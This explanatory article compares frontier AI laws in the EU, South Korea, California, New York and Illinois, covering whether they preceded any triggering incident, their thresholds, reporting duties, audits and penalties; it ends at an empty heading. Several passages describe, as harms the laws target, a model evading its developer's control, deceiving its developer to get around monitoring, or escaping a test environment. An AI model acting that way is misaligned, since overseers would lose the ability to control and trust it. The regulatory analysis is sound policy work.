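# Frontier AI laws passed before any triggering incident

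## What does it mean to pass an AI law before an incident?

Between 2024 and July 2026, the European Union, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois each enacted rules for the most capable artificial intelligence models. The rules largely target harm on a scale that no AI system had yet caused, such as an engineered epidemic, a crippling cyberattack, or a model that its developer can no longer control. Such laws are anticipatory, meaning that their sponsors justify them mainly by the harm they expect. Much safety legislation instead follows a disaster, such as a shipwreck or a factory fire. Whether the five AI laws broke that pattern depends on what would have counted as a triggering incident.

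### Frontier models and the harms in view

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at the leading edge of capability. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer chemistry questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, and that companies can build it into many products. Legislators have mostly identified frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because nobody has a direct measure of the leading edge that would work in a statute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs to the most dangerous class, and the US state laws cover models above 10^26. A computer doing a billion billion operations a second would take almost four months to reach the first threshold and a little over three years to reach the second.

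Compute is a suitable measure for a law written before any harm occurs because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, but it is only a proxy for risk. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the enacted text of California's law, which includes a finding that models behind the frontier may one day also pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need further legislation.

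The same law has the most widely copied definition of the harm itself. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must come about by one of three routes:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
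- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats this definition almost word for word. The EU uses a broader term, "systemic risk". *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm among the outcomes that the EU regime covers and the American laws leave out.

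### Streams, windows and focusing events

Political scientists have a standard account of how a problem leads to a law, and it does not strictly require a disaster. John Kingdon set it out in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of policymaking in Washington. He built on an earlier model of organisations, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes as one where problems, solutions, participants and occasions for decision exist independently and combine unpredictably. Kingdon reduced these to three "streams". In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should deal with. In the policy stream, specialists draft and refine proposals, often for years and often with no particular crisis in mind. The politics stream consists of the national mood, pressure from interest groups and the party balance in government.

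A law becomes possible when, at the same time, officials are paying attention to the problem, a workable proposal is available, and the politicians in charge have reason to adopt it. Kingdon called this a policy window. Windows are short, and most close with nothing passed. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) argue that advocates may need to have a solution ready before the problem gets attention, because attention tends to shift before anyone can design one from scratch. It is therefore ordinary for a proposal to exist before any disaster. If the AI laws are unusual, it is in how the problem came to officials' attention, which Kingdon called the problem stream.

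Officials notice problems by watching indicators, such as unemployment or crime rates, and through feedback on existing programmes. Kingdon thought these were often too weak on their own, and that a problem commonly needs a push from a "focusing event". He used the term loosely to include crises and disasters, but also symbols that catch on and policymakers' personal experiences.

Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, tightened the definition of a focusing event in 1997, and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes his version in full. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It is harmful or counts as "revealing the possibility of future harms", and the harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. The word "potential" is there because nobody can tell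 in advance whether an event will change the policy agenda.

The *Exxon Valdez* spill meets every criterion. The tanker ran aground off Alaska in March 1989 and spilled millions of gallons of crude oil along a coast that many Americans thought of as pristine. People across the country watched on television as the oil spread. Congress had long been deadlocked over oil-spill legislation, but the spill broke the deadlock, and the Oil Pollution Act became law in 1990. In Kingdon's terms, a proposal was already in the policy stream, and the spill brought attention and changed the politics.

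DeLeo, Taylor and their co-authors argue that COVID-19 was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, despite its effect on legislative agendas, because experts had expected something like it, it arrived over weeks, and it was not confined to one place. Emerging diseases usually reach the agenda through accumulating indicators. Concern about AI could plausibly grow the same way, as each generation of models scores higher on tests of dangerous skills, without a single event that alerts everyone at once.

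### Warning shots

In discussions of AI risk, the closest equivalent to a focusing event is a "warning shot", but writers define the term very differently. The topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, uses it only for a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of human extinction by making people more worried about the next one. It calls lesser events "warning signs". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to build advanced AI, describes a limited disaster, a "Chernobyl moment". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, includes the question of how researchers could set up controlled scenarios that would serve as convincing warning shots, which would not have to hurt anyone.

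Some of these definitions also include the event's effect on opinion. A 2020 discussion on the forum LessWrong, *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, defined a warning shot as an event that changes the minds of half the people who are currently sceptical. One reply objected that this was a very high bar, and that COVID-19 would probably fail it as a warning about worse pandemics. A more basic problem is that if an event must change minds to count as a warning shot, then "warning shots change minds" is true by definition and cannot be tested against evidence. A better definition is an AI incident, short of catastrophe, that reveals a danger clearly enough that people might act on it. Researchers can then check the historical record to see whether people did act.

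Even so, three kinds of event tend to get run together.

Realised harm is the plainest. Somebody died, lost money or lost the use of a system, and an AI model contributed to it.

A near miss is an event in which a dangerous process began in the real world but stopped short of harm, through luck or intervention. Other fields record these routinely. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) gives the example of biology laboratories, where the US National Institutes of Health treats any escape of an organism from containment as an incident, even if nobody came close to falling ill. The AI laws are less consistent. If a thief copies a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), California's law treats the theft as a "critical safety incident" only if death or bodily injury follows. *Designing escalation criteria for international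 AI incident response* (2026) finds only one trigger in that law that does not require confirmed harm. It applies when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring.

A capability demonstration shows that a model could do something dangerous. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of a model called Mythos because of its skill at hacking. According to CSIS, Mythos's reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own led the White House to consider government review of such models before release, an idea new to the administration. The concern was about what someone might do with the model, and no attack had prompted it.

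Demonstrations, near misses and harms can overlap. A model that breaks out of a test environment and reaches a stranger's computer has gone from demonstration to near miss, and perhaps to harm, in one episode. But whether lawmakers acted "before anything happened" depends on the distinction. The claim is false if "anything" includes demonstrations, which developers and outside researchers had been publishing for years, but it is at least worth testing if "anything" means realised harm.

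### A test for "no triggering incident"

Legislators pass a law before a triggering incident when its sponsors, its findings and the debates on it do not rely on any specific harm that has already occurred and is of the kind the law regulates.

"Specific" means that the event has a place and a date, so general remarks about rising cybercrime do not count. "Rest on" means that the case for the law would lose a main support without the event, so a passing mention in a speech is not enough. "Of the kind the law regulates" could refer to the size of the harm or to how the harm happened. If it refers to size, the event must involve 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses, and almost any law would count as passed before an incident. The stricter reading is based on how the harm happened. It includes a cyberattack that a frontier model carried out by itself, even if the damage was small, because a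 sponsor would want to cite that sort of early case. A biased hiring algorithm does real damage, but it is not a harm of this kind on either reading.

California's findings look easy to classify. They state that "there is concern" that advanced systems "could have" capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, and they name no event. The sponsors of New York's law argued in a similar way. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a press release from the day of signing, relies on the forecasts of an international expert panel and on a warning that the "policy window" for dealing with severe risks may soon close. (The phrase is Kingdon's, and by now the politicians use it themselves.)

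Illinois is harder to classify. Its Act opens with definitions rather than findings. At the signing ceremony, its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said the harms were not theoretical. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that he cited a mass shooting "inspired" by AI and the use of AI systems to attack a municipal water utility. Judged by its route, the utility attack is a serious candidate for a triggering incident. But Didech spoke almost six weeks after the House vote, and the test depends on what influenced legislators before they voted.

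The test has two limits. It examines only public reasons, so it can miss an event that may have influenced a legislator but never came up in debate. It is also narrower than Birkland's definition of a focusing event, which includes events that only reveal the possibility of harm. A law could therefore pass without a triggering incident but because of a focusing event, if a near miss or a demonstration was sudden and public enough to be one.

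### The order of events

An incident can trigger a law only if it happens first, so the test depends on which date is used for the law, and each law has several. The EU's are the most spread out. Negotiators reached an informal agreement on the AI Act on 9 December 2023, according to European Sources Online, but the Council of the EU did not give its final approval until the following May. An incident in the spring of 2024 would have come before enactment but too late to explain the agreement.

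New York's law has a similar gap. It passed both houses on 12 June 2025 (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended version, signed in March 2026, as a substantial overhaul. Events in those nine months could have shaped the law's details, but they cannot explain why the legislature wanted a law in the first place.

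The Illinois bill had been in the legislature since January 2025. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that it went back to committee that April and did not move again until 7 May 2026, about a month after the news of Mythos. The Senate then passed it 52–5 and the House 110–0, all within three weeks. The timing is consistent with a demonstration of capability having helped the bill pass, but does not prove it.

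| Law | Legislature passed it | Signed or promulgated | Frontier-model duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Parliament 13 March 2024; Council 21 May 2024 | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2025 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 26 December 2024 | 21 January 2025 | 22 January 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Assembly 12 September 2025; enrolled 13 September | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 12 June 2025; amendment 11 March 2026 | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
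| Illinois, SB 315 | Senate 21 May 2026; House 27 May; cleared both houses 29 May | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| **Hugging Face incident** | **July 2026, after the Illinois signing** | | |

The last row is an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. It happened after all five laws were enacted, so it cannot have caused any of them. It is unusually informative because any government response came when frontier AI laws were already in place.

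*Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a conference draft (Birkland, 2019), notes that an event's power to focus attention shows only in retrospect, and that the earlier studies looked for effects over the following two years. This suggests waiting until mid-2028 to judge the effects of what happened in July 2026. It also suggests that a search for a law's hidden trigger should cover roughly the two years before the law passed, not just the preceding weeks.

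A law's dates can also wrongly suggest that it responded to recent events. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, is dated 8 July 2026 and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, so it could be mistaken for a reaction to that month's news. Parliament had already adopted its position on 16 June (Council of the EU, 2026). Similarly, someone who knew only that duties under the New York and Illinois laws begin in January 2027 might think the states were responding to the events of summer 2026, but both governors had already signed by then.

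## What do the laws require, and how are they enforced?

The five laws mostly require developers to assess in writing how their models could contribute to a disaster, describe how they will manage the danger, and show the result to the public or to a regulator. None sets a level of risk above which a developer may not release a model. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's law, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the technical expertise, but it also gives public bodies some means of checking. The laws differ most in how much checking they provide for.

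### Which developers the laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sorts developers into two tiers and applies most of its duties only to the upper one. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or who has started training one and intends to pass that threshold. The count includes further training of an existing model, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can pass the threshold long after the original run. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. This includes the revenue of any company that controls it or that it controls, so a small laboratory inside a large group counts as large.

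New York and Illinois copied both thresholds. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill behind the March 2026 amendment, replaced the text that the governor had signed in December with one close to California's. The amended law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes as a de facto national standard, because developers will offer leading models nationwide anyway.

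The EU has a lower compute threshold and no revenue threshold. *Article 51* of the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models "with systemic risk". The Commission can also place a smaller model in that class, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and it can amend the threshold as the technology changes. California has a weaker way to keep its definitions current. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but the legislature would have to enact them.

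South Korea's AI Basic Act imposes safety duties on operators of AI systems that were trained with more than 10^26 operations and meet further criteria for how advanced and risky they are. Operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, run a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry.

### How the definitions turn a future harm into a present duty

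The state laws attach duties to a model's current capabilities, because nobody can comply with a duty about an event that may never happen. In its safety framework, a large developer must explain how it decides whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", what it does about such capabilities, and how the findings affect its decision to release the model. A developer can test for these capabilities by measuring, for example, how much a model helps a biologist with the steps of making a pathogen, even though no one has used a model to start an epidemic.

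Several phrases narrow the definition of "catastrophic risk". The 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage must arise from a "single incident", so a model that helped thousands of separate fraudsters steal a total of $1 billion would probably not qualify. The model must "materially contribute" to the harm, which means it must have played more than a trivial part but need not be the only cause. Information from a model does not count if people could find it in much the same form elsewhere. Lawful activity of the federal government is exempt, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as damage to property.

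The statutes do not define "foreseeable" or "material", and they let the developer set the capability thresholds, so a framework with very high thresholds still meets the requirement to have one. A developer may also loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. However, a developer that fails to comply with its own framework commits a violation in all three states.

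The EU's equivalent term, "systemic risk", is defined without figures. *Article 55*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu's unofficial edition of the Act, reproduces the definition from Article 3(65). The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the many products that companies build on one model. The words "reasonably foreseeable" allow the Commission to act on harm that has not yet occurred.

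*Recital 110*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is an explanatory passage that precedes the Act's articles. Its examples of risk range from major accidents and the disruption of critical sectors to effects on democratic processes and the spread of false content. It links the risk to a model's capabilities, reach, autonomy and access to tools.

This definition comes with a stronger duty than any in the state laws. *Article 55* requires a provider, the Act's word for a developer that puts a model on the market, to evaluate the model, to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", to report serious incidents, and to protect the model and its hardware against attack. A provider must therefore reduce the risk whatever its own plan says, whereas a developer in California must follow the plan it wrote for reducing risk. But the definition is so broad that nobody could tell from the Act alone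 how much reduction is enough.

A code of practice supplies much of the missing detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page describes three chapters, of which the one on safety and security concerns only the few providers of models with systemic risk. That chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess:

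- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
- offensive hacking;
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.

All of these risks except manipulation have a close counterpart in the American definition. A signatory must write a framework, decide in advance what level of each risk it will accept, and report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must still show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

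### What developers publish and what only the state sees

The state laws require a safety framework, which the statutes call a "frontier AI framework", to cover ten topics, including the security of unreleased model weights, the use of outside evaluators, the company's response to incidents, and the danger from its internal use of a model. New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, a phrase that California's text lacks. Most leading developers had published something similar before any law required it, as California's findings state. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* therefore presents SB 53 as an attempt to turn voluntary commitments into ones that the public can evaluate and the state can enforce.

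When a frontier developer of any size releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report. A smaller developer's report needs to include little more than the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, including their results and how much outside evaluators took part. Illinois requires these summaries to be machine-readable. Developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

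A model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has access to it, so large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential and go to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York. The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

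New York and Illinois also require a kind of registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement that names its owners and contacts. It must also pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The requirement resembles a licence, except that the state does not decide whether the model is safe. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid charges.

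The EU relies much less on publication. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers must also give the AI Office their technical documentation, including test results, on request, and give a separate version to companies that build on the model. Providers of openly released models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk. Outside researchers may therefore learn more from a California filing, although the EU regulator can demand more from providers than California's can.

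### Most incident reports come after the harm

A "critical safety incident" means nearly the same thing in the three states, and any one of four events qualifies:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results;
- harm results "from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
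- a model uses deception against its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.

The deception trigger is the only one that does not depend on harm. It applies only if a model deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". A model that broke into another company's computers without misleading its developer's monitoring would not meet this trigger, a limit that mattered in July 2026.

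Another problem is that the wording about catastrophic risk is ambiguous. Such a risk could "materialize" only when losses pass the 50-casualty or $1 billion mark, or when an event of the dangerous kind does some harm, even if luck keeps the losses small. The second reading would be more useful to a regulator, but a developer's lawyers could reasonably prefer the first.

California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a qualifying incident. New York gives them 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours, starting from reasonable belief, and requires developers to report to both its emergency management agency and the attorney general. Without the reasonable-belief standard, a company could delay the deadline by prolonging its internal investigation.

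All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The shorter deadline applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. Except in cases of deception, it therefore does not cover near misses, because the duty applies only after someone has been harmed.

California's statute has a second, slightly wider definition of "critical safety incident" in its chapter on whistleblowers. This definition also covers a theft of model weights that causes only property damage, and the model need not be a frontier model. The chapter protects employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, and the wider definition helps identify them. It does not expand what developers must report.

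Article 55 of the AI Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act also defines a serious incident by harm, but its threshold is much lower: one death, serious harm to one person's health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or an infringement of fundamental-rights law. The code of practice gives signatories two days to report the disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day rule covers the theft of a model's weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. Under these rules, the EU would hear about a stolen model that might never be reported to the American states.

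### Audits, whistleblowers and penalties

California does not require an outside audit. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) objects that the state therefore has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) defends the general approach, arguing that mandated transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The two positions are partly compatible, because a state could leave the content of safety practices to developers and still have an outsider confirm that they follow them.

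Illinois has chosen that combination. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the law firm Skadden, calls it a significant step beyond the other two states. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Under the text enacted by the Illinois General Assembly, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, reports any material deviation from the law's requirements, and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

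The audit tests compliance with the statute's section on frameworks and transparency, which includes a company's duty to follow its own framework. The auditor does not have to decide whether the framework is good enough, so an audit could certify that a company had faithfully followed a weak one.

New York's final law has no audit requirement or whistleblower protection, although earlier versions had both, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Both states also require large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation. In California, an employee who suffers retaliation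 can sue and recover legal fees. Illinois extended its general Whistleblower Act to any employee, not only safety staff, who discloses a violation in good faith. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

Apart from those employment claims, private citizens cannot sue a developer under the state laws. Only the attorney general can seek the main civil penalties, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes in its comparison, and those penalties apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but none of the three statutes provides a civil penalty if they fail to do so.

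The maximum penalty for a large developer in California is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have the same limit for a first violation and a limit of $3 million for each later one. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. In the EU, the European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same company, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing to give it access to a model for testing.

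| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act | South Korea, AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25 (presumption) | At least 10^26, plus other criteria |
| Revenue for full duties | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | No threshold | No threshold |
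| Main public documents | Safety framework; transparency reports | Safety framework; transparency reports | Transparency reports; safety framework and audit report from 2028 | Summary of training content | None under the high-compute duties |
| Main filings with the state | Internal-use risk summaries | Internal-use risk summaries; ownership statement | Internal-use risk summaries; ownership statement | Notification; technical documents on request | Results of risk management |
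| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | No fixed deadline |
| Outside checks | No required audit | No required audit | Annual audit from 2028 | Commission can evaluate the model | Ministry can investigate |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, with private lawsuits | None in the Act | Yes | Through the general EU directive | None in the high-compute duties |
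| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

The state laws allow federal rules to replace some or all of their requirements. California and New York may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard at least as strict as their own. Illinois will accept a federal substitute for its whole Act, but only if the substitute also requires independent audits.

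### A worked example

Suppose a privately owned American developer had revenue of $600 million last year and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It releases the model in all five jurisdictions in February 2028, when all the duties in the table apply.

- **California.** The developer must publish and follow a safety framework, review it yearly, and publish a transparency report with risk summaries by the day of release. It sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of internal-use risks every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and it must protect whistleblowers.
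- **New York.** The publications are much the same, but the reporting deadline is 72 hours. The developer also files a disclosure statement that names everyone with a stake of 5% or more, renews it every two years, and pays its share of the office's costs.
- **Illinois.** It has the duties that apply in New York, except that it renews the statement every year. It must also protect whistleblowers and hire an independent auditor annually.
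- **European Union.** The developer must document and evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, as Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act* shows. The model passes 10^25 operations one-thirtieth of the way through training, so the notice is due long before release.
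- **South Korea.** If the system also meets the other criteria, the operator assesses and reduces its risks, sets up incident monitoring and sends the results to the ministry.

*If revenue falls to $400 million*, the developer is no longer "large", and most of its American duties no longer apply, including the framework, the internal-use summaries, the disclosure statements and the audit. It must still publish a basic transparency report, avoid misleading statements, report incidents, and not retaliate against safety staff in California and Illinois. The first three duties carry no civil penalty. Its EU duties do not change, and the maximum fine there is €15 million because 3% of its turnover is now only $12 million.

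If the developer's revenue rises to $60 billion, its duties stay the same everywhere, and so do the maximum penalties in the American states. The EU's maximum penalty rises from around $18 million to $1.8 billion.

If compute falls to 3 × 10^25 operations and revenue is back at $600 million, the three state laws and South Korea's high-compute duties no longer apply. The EU's duties apply in full. If the developer later uses another 7 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning, the total reaches exactly 10^26, and any further training makes the state laws apply again.

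If the model's training compute falls to 8 × 10^24 floating-point operations, the EU no longer presumes that it poses systemic risk. The developer must still produce the documentation, copyright policy and training summary required for all general-purpose models, and the Commission could still designate the model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities matched those of larger ones.

In 2027, Illinois's disclosure and whistleblower rules apply, but the state does not yet require a framework or an audit. The Act sets no separate start date for transparency reports, so they also appear to begin in January 2027, although their risk summaries refer to a framework that developers need not write until a year later.

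Suppose the original developer's model evades control and does $200 million in damage to other companies' systems, but hurts nobody and does not deceive its developer. The event is probably a serious incident in the EU because of the property damage. In the three American states, it is reportable only on the broader reading of "materialization". If the same event also injures one person, all three states require a report, because the developer has lost control of the model and bodily injury has resulted.

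### Enforcement so far

In the best-documented dispute under California's SB 53, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as "high". According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's own framework required models with that rating to have safeguards against deceiving people or sabotaging work, and OpenAI had released the model without them.

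OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and read the passage as requiring those safeguards only when high cyber capability was combined with an ability to act autonomously over long periods. It did not think the model had shown that ability.

The disagreement was over how to interpret OpenAI's own framework. SB 53 excuses reasonable, good-faith errors in public statements about risk, but it has no matching exception for failing to follow a framework, so a reasonable but mistaken interpretation would not excuse OpenAI. That gives developers a reason to write frameworks in general terms. According to Singer and colleagues, California still has to decide how much detail to require. The Midas Project could argue only from what OpenAI had published, whereas an auditor under the Illinois model would at least have seen the internal test results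 and had to report any material deviation.

Incident reporting is harder to judge from outside because the reports are exempt from public-records requests and the public will see only anonymous totals. California will begin publishing these totals in January 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. Until then, the absence of published incidents is weak evidence that none occurred.

New York was preparing for its law's November 2026 start date with a registration portal for developers and a unit in the attorney general's office. The statute also allows a new office in the Department of Financial Services to consider additional reporting and publication requirements by regulation. California's Office of Emergency Services does not have as general a power. New York's rules could therefore become stricter without another vote in the legislature.

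The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, but the Commission could not fine a provider for breaking them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. Before imposing a fine, it must give the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Providers of models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

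South Korea's enforcement is more lenient. Its maximum fine is for ignoring a corrective order, not directly for failing to manage risk, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines.

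## How did rules for the most powerful models enter EU and South Korean law?

EU legislators added the rules for the most capable models to a bill that originally had none. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, each wrote their own version and then negotiated a common text with the Commission in meetings called trilogues. The dates of the drafts show which rules predate OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

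### General-purpose AI in the Council's drafts, 2021 to 2022

The Commission's proposal regulated AI according to its use. A program that screened job applicants would face strict duties, while a spam filter would face none. But a general-purpose model has no single intended use. Uuk (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, pointed out this gap in a consultation in August 2021. This is an insider's account, since Uuk leads the institute's European policy work and helped shape the later rules.

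The Council first responded by proposing to exempt developers of general-purpose AI. *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), by the think tank Open Future, describes the Slovenian presidency's draft of November 2021, which stated that putting a general-purpose system on the market should not in itself trigger any of the Act's duties. Those duties would begin only when somebody used the system for a high-risk purpose. Uuk treats this draft as the earliest hint that general-purpose AI might need separate treatment.

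When France held the presidency, it reversed the exemption. Its May 2022 draft deleted the Slovenian article and imposed some duties on providers of general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems", according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). The argument was that a small firm building a hiring tool on another company's model cannot inspect the training data or correct the model's faults, so it is fair for the company that made the model to share the responsibility. The French definition, in a text from the Council of the EU (2022), covered a system no matter how its provider released it, including openly.

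OpenAI later told TIME that EU policymakers had asked for its input in September 2022, and that it had explained how it deployed systems like GPT-3 and commented on the draft AI Act. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act* reports that the company successfully argued against putting its general-purpose systems in the high-risk category.

That same month the Czech presidency softened the French text. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), dated 23 September 2022, no longer applied selected high-risk requirements directly to general-purpose systems. Instead, the Commission would decide later, after an impact assessment, how to adapt them. The draft already listed text, video and images from "generative AI systems" among the outputs that the Act would cover.

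According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*, governments settled this version on 18 November 2022, 12 days before ChatGPT's release. Germany recorded its support in a statement that the Council of the EU (2022) published on 25 November. On 30 November, the day ChatGPT came out, the employers' federation BusinessEurope (2022) objected that broad regulation of general-purpose systems "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". The text was finished before ChatGPT was public, though its formal adoption by ministers on 6 December can make it look like a response.

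The Council's position had no compute threshold and no stricter class for powerful models. According to a Council of the EU (2022) press release, the new provisions covered general-purpose technology that a company later builds into a high-risk system. They addressed the same harms as the rest of the bill, such as discrimination in hiring.

### Parliament turns from systems to models

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023 (cited in Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). The European Parliament had not yet adopted its position on the AI Act, so it could respond in its draft. On 14 June 2023 it voted for a new Article 28b on "foundation models", large models that companies can adapt to many tasks.

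The Council wanted to regulate general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses, and to let the Commission specify the requirements. Parliament instead wanted to regulate the underlying model before anyone built it into a product, and to write the requirements into the law itself.

Gstrein and colleagues summarise the reasoning as explained by Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss. Developers would look early for problems such as language bias, whatever the model's eventual use. More testing would make models more predictable and secure, and more documentation would make them easier to understand. These arguments mainly concern reliability, rights and the supply chain. A legislator could accept all of them without believing that a model might help to start an epidemic or escape its developer's control.

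### The origin of the systemic-risk tier

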